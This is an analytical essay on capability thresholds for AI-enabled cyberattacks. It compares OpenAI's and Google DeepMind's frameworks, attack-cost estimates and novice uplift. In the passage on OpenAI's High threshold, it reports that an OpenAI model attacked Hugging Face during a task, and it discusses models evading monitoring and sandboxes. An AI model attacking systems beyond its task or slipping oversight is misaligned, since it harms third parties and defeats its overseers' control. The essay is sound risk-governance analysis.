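# Is "AI lifts novices to professional level" a sound risk threshold for AI cyber capabilities?

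## Capability thresholds and levels of attacker skill

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish frameworks for managing the severe risks of their models, including cyberattacks. Most of these frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that, once reached, oblige the developer to apply stated safeguards. One candidate for the cyber threshold is based on the attacker's skill. A model would reach it by enabling someone who uses a computer every day but has never studied security to break into a company's network about as well as a penetration tester, a professional whom companies pay to attack their systems and find weaknesses. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind words its current cyber threshold this way, so the question is whether this would be a good threshold.

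*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations within a month in early 2025. An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. This one scanned thousands of remote-access points, entered company networks, collected passwords, wrote malware, copied out data and drafted ransom demands of up to $500,000. The case shows that a person with little skill can complete an attack with an agent's help. It is harder to tell whether this criminal worked at a professional's level, because there is no professional attack on the same networks to compare it with.

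### What a threshold does

Setting a threshold is the second of four steps. The first is to build a threat model, which describes who might misuse a model, against whom and by what route. If the worry is that unskilled criminals will hold hospitals to ransom, the developer asks what a model would have to be able to do before such people could manage it, and sets that level of capability as the threshold. The third step is to run evaluations, which test whether a given model has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer applies the safeguards it promised: training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering what goes in and out, limiting who may use the model, or tightening security around the model itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets out the same sequence and adds that evaluations work only if testers draw out everything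 the model can do, because otherwise they will underestimate it.

None of these steps measures the danger itself, which is harm to people and institutions. Established risk management describes that danger by how severe and how likely the harm would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that AI developers mostly use a level of capability instead. Similarly, drink-driving law is meant to prevent crashes, but the police measure alcohol in the breath because they can do that at the roadside before anyone has crashed.

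Developers could have chosen a different sign. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compares four:

- Compute thresholds go by the computing power used in training, which is the easiest thing to measure, though more computing power does not always bring more risk.
- Capability thresholds track risk better, and evaluations can test for them, with difficulty.
- Outcome thresholds start from a particular disaster and ask how much the model contributes to it, so they depend on somebody writing realistic and complete scenarios.
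- Risk thresholds put a limit on the likelihood or severity of harm directly, and nobody can yet estimate those reliably.

Capability thresholds have become the usual choice for cyber risk, but capability is an imperfect guide to harm. Jackson and colleagues point out that the same capability may be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another, depending on the defences in place and who is attacking. They would also rather see probabilities than a strict yes-or-no threshold, since a model just under the line is hardly safer than one just over it. This is a fair point about describing risk, but a developer that worked with probabilities would still have to pick the one at which it is obliged to act.

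### The stages of an attack

An attack chain is the ordered series of stages from finding a target to causing the intended effect, which the defence company Lockheed Martin divides into seven. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to estimate the cost of each stage in thirteen attacks of exceptionally high impact from 2010 onwards, including the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers then converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000.

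The last column below converts the dollars back into time, assuming that the whole sum pays for labour and that the salary covers 260 working days.

| Stage | Lockheed Martin's term | Average share of total | Average cost | Expert working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Reconnaissance | 19.2% | $44,800 | 23 |
| Getting in | Weaponization | 35.9% | $206,700 | 107 |
| Getting in | Delivery | 8.3% | $15,800 | 8 |
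| Getting in | Exploitation | 9.8% | $19,300 | 10 |
| Extending access | Installation | 3.2% | $8,300 | 4 |
| Extending access | Command and control | 6.4% | $17,300 | 9 |
| Causing the effect | Actions on objectives | 17.6% | $525,000 | 273 |

Finding a target means learning about an organisation, its staff and the software it runs. This takes an expert about a month of work, mostly spent gathering information. Attackers who do not care which organisation they attack can skip most of this work.

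Getting in takes more than half of the total, most of it spent on preparation. The attacker needs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a software flaw to do what the software's owner did not allow, and usually some malware that detection tools will miss. This requires programming skill and the ability to take apart software whose source code is not public. The hardest version starts from a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Finding one can take an expert months. There are also easier ways in. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked specialists how attackers might steal research secrets from AI companies. The specialists rated using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and deceiving employees as feasible even for amateurs, because these routes depend on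 mistakes by the defender. The skill needed at this stage therefore varies greatly with the victim.

Extending access means keeping a foothold that survives restarts and security scans, and controlling it through a hidden channel. The main skill required is stealth, and the experts' estimates for this stage come to about 13 working days. The final stage, in which the attacker steals, encrypts or disrupts something, has no typical cost. The average is $525,000, but it falls to $16,500 without SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage operation.

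These numbers are rough, since each case was estimated by only one or two experts, with comments from a second person where there was only one. The thirteen attacks are among the most damaging of their period, so an ordinary break-in at a small firm should cost far less. The estimates also assume the skill of a Google professional and leave out the cost of acquiring it, which may be the largest cost for a beginner.

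Rodriguez and colleagues count a stage as a bottleneck if it accounts for at least a tenth of an attack's total cost. By that measure, preparation was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and reconnaissance in seven. In the stricter sense, a bottleneck is the stage or resource that limits how many attacks succeed, which may not be the most expensive stage.

### Novices, professionals and elite attackers

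A novice has general computer skills but no training or experience in offensive security. Working alone, a novice can exploit a leaked password or trick an employee, but tends to get stuck when a step in the attack requires specialised tools. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, describes this difficulty in capture-the-flag contests, where players break into practice systems to find a hidden token. Newcomers to these contests face complicated tools and procedures whose logic is hard for an outsider to see.

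A professional is a working penetration tester, or an equally skilled criminal, who can carry out every stage of an attack on an ordinary company. An elite attacker belongs to a small, well-resourced team, usually state-backed, that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American policy research organisation RAND, uses a finer scale that sorts cyber operations into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. Each row of the table gives roughly the most that an operation in that category can draw on.

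| Category | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major | Crime syndicates; also insiders |
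| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level, built over decades | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

A novice belongs at the bottom of this scale, probably below the benchmark attacker for OC1, who already has some professional expertise. A single professional is at OC2, and ten professionals with money and infrastructure are at OC3. Elite attackers, at OC4 and OC5, may work in small teams, but they have an institution's support. RAND stresses that the categories are points on a continuum, so little should depend on exactly where the boundaries fall. Still, there is a real gap between OC3 and the levels above it. Of the 38 attack methods in the report, experts judged eight likely to be infeasible for anyone up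 to OC3 and feasible for OC4 or OC5. States also reuse the tools they have developed, so their next attack costs much less than the full cost of building the capability would suggest.

The OC levels describe operations, which require more than skill. Between OC1 and OC2, the budget grows tenfold, the operation lengthens from days to weeks, and the attacker acquires infrastructure. A novice whom AI raised to professional skill would have closed part of the difference between the two levels. Whether she closed the rest would depend on whether the AI also saved her time and money.

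The groups also differ in where they get their AI. In its assessment of the period to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected that only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to make full use of AI in advanced operations. It expected most other groups to adapt commercial and open-source models. A developer's safeguards on its own product therefore affect some attackers more than others.

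### Uplift and its baselines

Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with AI, compared with a stated baseline without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that safety researchers use the term for gains that create or increase risk, while people who study work performance use it for any gain. It recommends replacing the term "uplift studies" with a description that names the AI system, the alternative it is compared with, the outcome and the population.

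The baseline that the new model is compared with matters most here. Suppose novices complete 10 of 100 attack tasks with no AI or internet, 20 with a search engine, 45 with last year's best model and 50 with the new one. The new model's uplift is then 40 tasks over no AI or internet, 30 over a search engine and 5 over last year's model.

Studies have usually taken internet search as the baseline, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Keeping AI out of that baseline is getting harder, because search engines now include it and participants can consult a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that some developers give their control groups "2023 level online resources" to exclude AI. Both problems would also arise in a cyber trial.

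A developer might measure uplift against last year's models, because attackers can already use them and the developer wants to know what the new release will change. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours limiting how much AI increases risks that existed before it, such as cyberattacks, but finds it unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and if so, whether it should include the company's own. Suppose each year's model lets novices complete 5 more tasks than the previous year's, and the threshold is an uplift of 10 tasks over the previous model. No release crosses the threshold, but after six years novices can complete 30 more tasks than at the start. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

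Expert-equivalence instead compares a novice using AI with an unassisted professional, and is met when the novice performs about as well on the same attack tasks. The professional's unassisted skill does not rise when a new model comes out. If professionals complete 50 of the 100 invented tasks, the new model meets the condition, even though it lets novices complete only 5 more tasks than last year's model did.

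### The four candidates

AI can help attackers in more than one way, and Rodriguez and colleagues separate "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous. The candidate thresholds differ in which kind of help they count and who receives it:

- **Expert-equivalence:** safeguards become due when a novice with AI performs about as well as an unassisted professional on the same attack tasks.
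- **Attack volume:** safeguards become due when a model would let attackers attempt a stated multiple of the attacks they now attempt in a given period.
- **Cost per attack:** safeguards become due when a model cuts by a stated factor all the money and labour an attacker spends on one attempt, including failed steps.
- **Help to skilled attackers:** safeguards become due when a model improves by a stated amount on what professionals or elite attackers can do without it.

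## What the developers' frameworks say about cyber thresholds

In May 2024, Google DeepMind published a cyber threshold defined by what an unskilled attacker could do with a model. It replaced that threshold in February 2025 with one based on cost. OpenAI's current framework has a threshold for novices who want to make biological or chemical weapons, but its cyber thresholds mention no level of human skill. None of these texts compares a novice using AI with an unassisted professional.

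### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of the company's plan for capabilities that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at Critical opens a new route with no ready precedent, and OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place during development.

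OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". For example, the model might automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real operations. OpenAI is concerned that such a model could increase the volume of existing kinds of attack enough to upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

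If a new model let a gang of ten professionals attack 500 companies a month instead of five, it would have removed a bottleneck without making anyone in the gang more skilled. A model that turned a thousand novices into competent penetration testers would reach High only if a shortage of skilled people is one of the things limiting attacks, and OpenAI takes no position on that in the framework.

A forum post from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticizes the High threshold as vague and objects to the word "automating", since AI might greatly strengthen human attackers well before it automates their work. The threshold can be read more broadly, though, because OpenAI introduces its two examples with "including". A model that made every skilled attacker ten times faster could still count as removing a bottleneck, even if people still ran each operation. The complaint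 about vagueness is harder to answer, because OpenAI does not say how much attackers must be able to scale up or how well protected a "reasonably hardened" target is. Two careful testers could therefore examine the same model and disagree about whether it meets the threshold.

High also covers OpenAI's concern that a model with strong cyber skills, if it could also pursue a long task without direction, might get past the company's monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments for testing). A model at High therefore needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. The concern is realistic, because in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to complete a task, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports. Expert-equivalence is about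 what a person can do with a model, so a developer that used it as a threshold would need a separate one for attacks that nobody ordered.

A model can also reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI fears that a single actor with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. If a model reaches Critical, the framework commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

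A model at the Critical threshold can do by itself roughly what an elite attacker does. A novice with such a model would be far more dangerous than an unassisted penetration tester. Lifting novices to professional level therefore belongs well below Critical, probably near High.

OpenAI has since restated the Critical threshold in plainer words. *Path to Astra*, the September 2026 post in which OpenAI first placed a model at this level, describes a model that finds unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and works out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". The framework's phrase, "without human intervention", is stricter. A model whose user steps in three or four times during an attack would fit the post's description but arguably not the framework's. The post's summary also leaves out the condition about every level of severity. A public summary does not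 amend the framework, but it may show how OpenAI interprets the threshold in practice.

The evidence for a threshold like this looks quite different from a study of novices. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers in November 2026 with a Critical rating, it reported that its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. These results show what experts can do with the model, but not how far a beginner would get with it.

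### Where OpenAI does refer to skill

The biological and chemical thresholds in the same framework do depend on who is using the model. A model reaches High if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this help against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. One way to reach Critical is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

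This threshold requires the novice to succeed at a particular task, but not to work as well as a trained biologist. OpenAI's novice also knows more than the novice in a cyber version would, because the framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. In cybersecurity, that might mean a programmer or a network administrator rather than an office worker who has never studied security. A threshold that starts from a programmer is easier for a model to reach because the model has less to teach.

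A professional standard does appear in the self-improvement category, where a model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable "mid-career research engineer" as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. Like expert-equivalence, this threshold uses a recognisable level of human skill as its standard. But the people who receive the help are already experts, and the assistant has to meet the standard. Expert-equivalence for cyber would combine the novice from the biological threshold with the professional standard from this one, and no threshold in OpenAI's framework has both.

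OpenAI's framework does not explain why it treats the areas differently, but the harms listed beside each threshold in its table suggest a possible reason. For biological and chemical weapons, the listed concern is more frequent terrorism by people outside governments, using known agents. If most such people fail because they lack expertise, it makes sense to watch for the point when a model supplies it. For cyberattacks, the listed concern is volume.

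OpenAI could have written a cyber threshold for novices without changing its general approach. It decides which capabilities deserve thresholds by applying five tests, which it credits partly to Meta's Frontier AI Framework. Frontier AI must be a plausible cause of the harm, testers must be able to measure the relevant capability, and the harm must be severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. An outcome is net new if existing tools could not produce it without frontier AI, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".

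Under OpenAI's test, ransomware in hospitals, an old problem, can still count as new because of its scale, threat actor or cost. An attack on a thousand hospitals in one week would be new in scale. An attack by an untrained teenager on a hospital that only a skilled gang could have breached before would be new in its threat actor. The same attack for $50 would be new in cost. The test does not rank the three, and OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of a fixed baseline for what counts as new. The test only determines which areas OpenAI tracks, and once cybersecurity had passed it, OpenAI wrote the High threshold around scale.

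### What changed after OpenAI's 2023 version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of "many individuals". The 2025 version replaced "many individuals" with a rough number, "thousands of people".

The 2025 revision also reduced the capability levels to two. OpenAI presented this as a clarification, because each remaining level corresponds to specific commitments. That is an advantage in a document meant to make a company act, but it means that High covers a wide range of capabilities. A model that automates ordinary break-ins and a model that falls just short of finding and exploiting zero-days in critical systems unaided are both at High, though they call for rather different precautions.

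### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) introduced Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), thresholds at which a model could pose heightened risk without mitigations. Two concerned cyberattacks. A model reached "Cyber enablement level 1" if it was "capable of enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks", such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. It reached "Cyber autonomy level 1" if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security.

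The company gave a reason for each threshold in the first version. The threshold for unskilled attackers covered severe attacks on important targets. These required a lot of expertise and effort at every stage of the attack chain, and a model that was good at programming and using tools could help amateurs through the difficult steps. The threshold for automation covered attacks on weakly protected organisations. People with limited expertise could already carry these out, so the danger was that automation would make them much cheaper and allow attackers to launch them at scale.

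The enablement CCL is the closest Google DeepMind's framework has come to expert-equivalence, but the two still differ. Disrupting a power grid is well beyond what most working penetration testers could do alone, so a model that made amateurs as good as those testers would satisfy expert-equivalence but probably not reach the enablement CCL. The CCL was therefore a late threshold, even though it was about beginners. It specified a type of person and a result, so evaluators would know roughly what to look for, but it didn't define how unskilled the amateur is or how often they would have to succeed.

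Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) dropped amateurs from its cyber threshold and evidently shifted the focus to capable groups. A model reached the new "Cyber uplift level 1" if it significantly assisted with high-impact attacks and cut their overall cost or resource needs by "an order of magnitude or more" (at least tenfold). The accompanying rationale was that "fairly well-resourced threat actors" could attack critical businesses, government bodies and infrastructure for less, and so perhaps much more often. The company also noted that defenders might improve in response.

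The autonomy CCL became easier to reach at the same time. Version 1.0 required a model to automate attacks fully, while version 2.0 required it to "drastically reduce the cost" of complete attacks on weakly protected organisations and gave full automation as one example. A model that still needed a person to approve each step could therefore qualify under version 2.0.

The big improvement in version 2.0 was a number, "tenfold", which can be checked against estimates of what an attack costs. Google DeepMind's own researchers were working on such estimates. In the thirteen major attacks that Rodriguez and colleagues studied, preparing the exploit and malware accounted for an average of 35.9% of the cost. If a model made this preparation free, the total cost of an attack with average proportions would fall by only a little more than a third. To cut the total tenfold, the model would have to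 make everything free except keeping a foothold and controlling it, which together account for 9.6%. A model would therefore meet the threshold only if it saved money at almost every stage of the attack.

The drawback of measuring cost is that it is hard to account for novices. A new model might let untrained people carry out an attack for $300,000, the same amount it costs a professional team with or without the model. If that is the model's only effect, existing attackers save nothing, but many more people can attack. The model has cut the cost only if the calculation includes the years of training that novices no longer need, in which case the saving is enormous. The estimates by Rodriguez and colleagues leave out that training, so they would show no saving and the model would stay below the threshold.

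Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (September 2025) also removed the number. It has a single cyber CCL, which a model reaches if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The CCL does not specify a group of attackers, and Google removed the separate autonomy CCL. Google gives no reason for any of these changes in the document.

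The new wording is attractive because it focuses on harm, which is the underlying concern. A model could cross the threshold by making attacks cheaper or more numerous, by enabling novices to carry them out, or by helping a state find zero-days, so a developer no longer has to guess in advance which of these will matter most.

However, nobody can observe expected harm in a laboratory, so Google has to estimate it by judging how many attackers would use the model, which targets they would choose, how well defenders would respond and how much damage would follow. Google calls its CCL a capability threshold, but the CCL depends heavily on an estimate of risk, so it is close to what the Frontier Model Forum calls a risk threshold.

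"Severe scale" could also mean either the size of a possible attack or the expected harm after allowing for probability. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack by one percentage point, which adds $1 billion a year in expected harm. The model has probably reached the CCL on the first reading, but $1 billion might be too little on the second. OpenAI puts figures on severe harm, but Google's framework doesn't.

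The autonomy CCL in version 2.0 was designed for weakly protected victims such as dentists, schools and small manufacturers. Without that threshold, it is unclear whether version 3.0 covers thousands of cheap attacks on them. Together, these attacks could do a great deal of damage, but version 3.0 requires uplift with "high impact cyber attacks", and no single one would be high-impact.

Google assesses a model by developing specific scenarios for each area of risk and running "early warning evaluations", which are tests with an alert threshold set so that a model should cross it before reaching the CCL. The published framework does not include the cyber scenarios or the alert thresholds. One of the tests could well involve novices and professionals, and the results could inform the judgement about harm, but readers of the framework cannot tell. Under version 2.0, they could at least ask whether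 costs had fallen tenfold.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) leaves the cyber CCL unchanged but raises the security that Google recommends for models that reach it. Earlier versions recommended the second of RAND's security levels for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Version 3.1 adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google accepts that states might want to steal such a model, but argues that even higher security would hold back innovation too much, given that automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage.

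Version 3.1 also introduces a lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for risks of significant but not severe harm. Google has set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and another for misalignment, meaning models that might undermine human control. It has not set one for cyber, although it may add more. A novice-to-professional threshold would fit naturally at this level, because a professional can do serious damage to an ordinary company without causing anything close to a national disaster.

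Google DeepMind's biological threshold, like OpenAI's, still specifies the kind of attacker being helped. It referred to a "non-expert" in version 1.0 of the framework and a "low-resourced actor" in version 2.0, and since version 3.0 it has covered "low to medium resourced actors". The threshold now describes the attacker's resources instead of their skill. Only the cyber threshold no longer specifies an attacker at all.

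### Two baselines in Google's current framework

Google measures models against a fixed baseline without generative AI, which avoids the "boiling frog" problem. But when it decides whether a model that has reached the CCL has good enough safeguards, it also considers what other publicly available models can do. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. So Google can accept light safeguards on a model that gives attackers far more help than they would have without AI, if a competitor's model already gives them nearly as much.

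This reasoning is sound for one company considering one release, because refusing to answer a question achieves little if the attacker can get the answer elsewhere. But when several companies reason this way, each can cite the others to justify weaker safeguards. Rewriting the cyber CCL as expert-equivalence would not solve this problem, because it would only determine when Google has to review its safeguards. The comparison with other companies' models would still influence how strong those safeguards have to be.

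### The thresholds side by side

The table lists the cyber thresholds with any expert-equivalence in their wording, followed by OpenAI's two skill-based thresholds from other areas. "None stated" means the wording of the threshold itself contains no expert-equivalence.

| Threshold | Whose ability | Which task | Baseline | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-equivalence | A novice with AI | The attack tasks that professionals perform | An unassisted professional | About equal performance |
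| OpenAI, High, 2025 | The model, or attackers using it | Scaling cyber operations | Existing bottlenecks, with no date | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical, 2025 | The model with tools | Zero-day exploits, or new kinds of attack, against hardened targets | None stated | For zero-days, "many" systems and every level of severity |
| Google DeepMind, 1.0, enablement | An amateur with the model | Sophisticated and severe attacks | None stated | None stated |
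| Google DeepMind, 1.0, autonomy | The model | Opportunistic attacks on weakly protected organisations | None stated | Full automation |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0, uplift | Any attacker | High-impact attacks | None stated | At least a tenfold cut in cost or resources |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0, autonomy | Any attacker | Complete attacks on weakly protected organisations | None stated | A "drastic" cut in cost |
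| Google, 3.0 and 3.1, uplift | Any attacker | High-impact attacks | No generative AI | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | A novice with a basic technical background | Creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" help |
| OpenAI, High, self-improvement | OpenAI's researchers with the model | AI research | The same researchers in 2024 | As much help as a mid-career engineer for each |

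Of the two companies' cyber thresholds in the table, only one has included a number, and it lasted less than eight months. Expert-equivalence also lacks a number until someone decides how close "about equal" has to be. However, testers can recruit experts and observe their performance as a baseline, and most of the thresholds in the table have no comparable baseline.

### OpenAI's planned rewrite

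OpenAI's half of the table may soon be out of date. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, now that models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the document dates from 2023. Earlier that month, OpenAI had pointed out that it first published the framework well before models came near these levels.

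Reaching the top of a scale is a good reason to revise it. OpenAI's framework has no cyber threshold above Critical, so it cannot rate a more dangerous successor to a Critical model any higher. The instruction to stop development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards also becomes less informative once the company has specified them. The important question is then whether those safeguards still suffice for a stronger model, which cannot be determined from a threshold that the earlier model already crossed.

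It is unclear how much OpenAI intends to change the framework. Infosecurity Magazine says the company is looking to "evolve" it, which could mean less than a rewrite. The measures announced alongside this mostly concern controlling models that OpenAI is still developing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI's 18 November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, likewise deals with alignment, sandboxing, blocking and monitoring.

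OpenAI had apparently not replaced its Preparedness Framework by the end of November 2026, and it was still using the High and Critical levels when it rated GPT-6 Cyber earlier that month. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice, but it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

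One hint of OpenAI's thinking is its essay of 30 November, which proposed that the industry agree on successive capability thresholds and show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI considers perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for these thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and OpenAI treats it as the nearest thing to an IQ score for models. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

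The proposal is about limits on superintelligence in general, and OpenAI may well keep separate thresholds for cyberattacks. Perplexity would be a poor replacement for those thresholds. Like training compute, it is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but two models with the same perplexity could give attackers very different amounts of help if only one had been trained to break into networks.

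## The case for a novice-to-professional threshold

Worry about unskilled attackers is common in the AI industry. The Frontier Model Forum says its members' frameworks have broadly converged on two cyber thresholds, one for models that help non-experts and one for models that carry out whole attacks without human help. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) rates a model High if it gives "meaningful uplift" to people of low to medium skill in carrying out highly disruptive or destructive attacks. Amazon's threshold concerns someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of offensive security. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists lower barriers to entry among the ways a model could enable large attacks, but neither its cyber tiers nor the company's High and Critical thresholds specify a level of human skill.

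Expert-equivalence requires the attacker to perform as well as a professional, which Microsoft's and Amazon's thresholds do not. The reasons for worrying about unskilled attackers are much the same for all three.

### Intent, skill and restraint

The argument has four premises:

1. More people are willing to attack computer systems than know how to do it.
2. Learning how takes years, and this keeps most of the willing from attacking.
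3. A model that supplies the skill removes that restraint for all its users at once.
4. The attackers it creates are numerous, hard to deter and hard to watch.

If all four are true, a developer should have safeguards ready by the time its model gives novices professional skill.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, contains the fullest statement of this reasoning. Amodei argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, and such people rarely want to kill strangers. AI could break the correlation by giving a "disturbed loner" the ability of a virologist. Amodei focuses mostly on biology, but he says much of the argument also applies to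 cyberattacks.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier makes the argument about hacking directly in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (June 2026). He starts with the "script kiddie", someone who attacks systems with tools that other people wrote and barely understands them. As such tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier thinks AI is speeding this up, and that people who have the ability without the skill are often outsiders who aren't bound by professional norms. Script kiddies also used to need a skilled programmer to have written the right tool. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues point out in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that an AI agent can now write and run one on request.

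Scarce skill also protects organizations that are not worth an expert's time. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls this "attacker scarcity" and explains that because expertise is rare, each group can pursue only a limited number of targets, so a 50-employee software company has little reason to fear a targeted intrusion by experts. If expertise becomes a commodity, as Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) predicts, that company loses this protection.

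A hypothetical country of 100 million adults illustrates how large the effect could be. One adult in 1,000 would extort money from a company if it were easy, and one in 2,000 has a penetration tester's skill. If willingness and skill are unrelated, 50 people have both. A model that gave everyone the skill would raise that number to 100,000. If training discourages crime, as Amodei and Schneier believe, the starting number is below 50 and the increase is even larger.

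Cybercrime may not fit that pattern. Hardly anyone wants to start a pandemic, but many people want money, and some will study for years to get it. If would-be extortionists are ten times as likely as other people to learn the skill, the country already has 500 skilled criminals. The model then multiplies their number by 200 instead of 2,000, which is still a huge increase. This estimate assumes that lack of skill is what holds the others back, which is disputed.

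Most of the 100,000 would also never act. Amodei considers this the best objection to his argument, since a model could in principle be useful for an attack without bad actors choosing to use it. A disturbed person may lack the patience for a biological project that takes months, but patience is probably less of an obstacle in a cyberattack, where an agent can do most of the tedious work. If only one in fifty willing people acted, the country would have 2,000 attackers, four times the 500 in the less favourable case.

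These people would be hard to deter. A penetration tester who turns to crime risks a career. Governments can threaten a hostile state with sanctions, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests that the most skilled groups may pay more attention to international norms. None of this applies to someone with no security career and no known associates, and the police would have little reason to watch such a person before the first attack.

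The culprit might be easier to find after the attack. Amodei observes that skill makes attackers hard to catch, and gives the example of Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years while sending bombs. A novice with AI may hide well on a victim's network but then make an elementary mistake when spending the ransom.

### Professionals who already have the skill

Thousands of penetration testers can already break into an ordinary company, and the world copes with them, so treating their level of skill as dangerous may seem odd.

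The threshold concerns who has the skill. Schneier points out that any doctor knows how to poison someone without leaving a trace, and any bridge engineer knows where to put the explosives. He argues that few of them commit such crimes because their long training also instils a moral code. Giving everyone the same knowledge would bypass that safeguard. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* similarly argues that the same model can pose very different risks in the hands of a novice, an expert, a well-equipped organisation and a state, because each already has a different share of what an attack needs. A model that is only as good as a penetration tester may save a penetration tester some time while giving a novice nearly everything she lacked.

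A developer whose model reaches the threshold could therefore still give it to vetted professionals, who already have the skill, while keeping its offensive abilities from the public.

The reply is weaker when applied to criminals who already have professional skill, because their training did not stop them from committing crimes. A model that gives more criminals that skill adds to an existing kind of danger, so the harm depends on how many gain it and what they attack.

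### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that AI lifts novices to professional level could mean any of the following:

- A novice with AI completes a single professional task, such as writing a working exploit for a known flaw.
- A novice with AI completes a whole attack chain.
- A novice with AI matches a professional across varied targets, succeeding about as often on networks that differ in their software, layout and defences.

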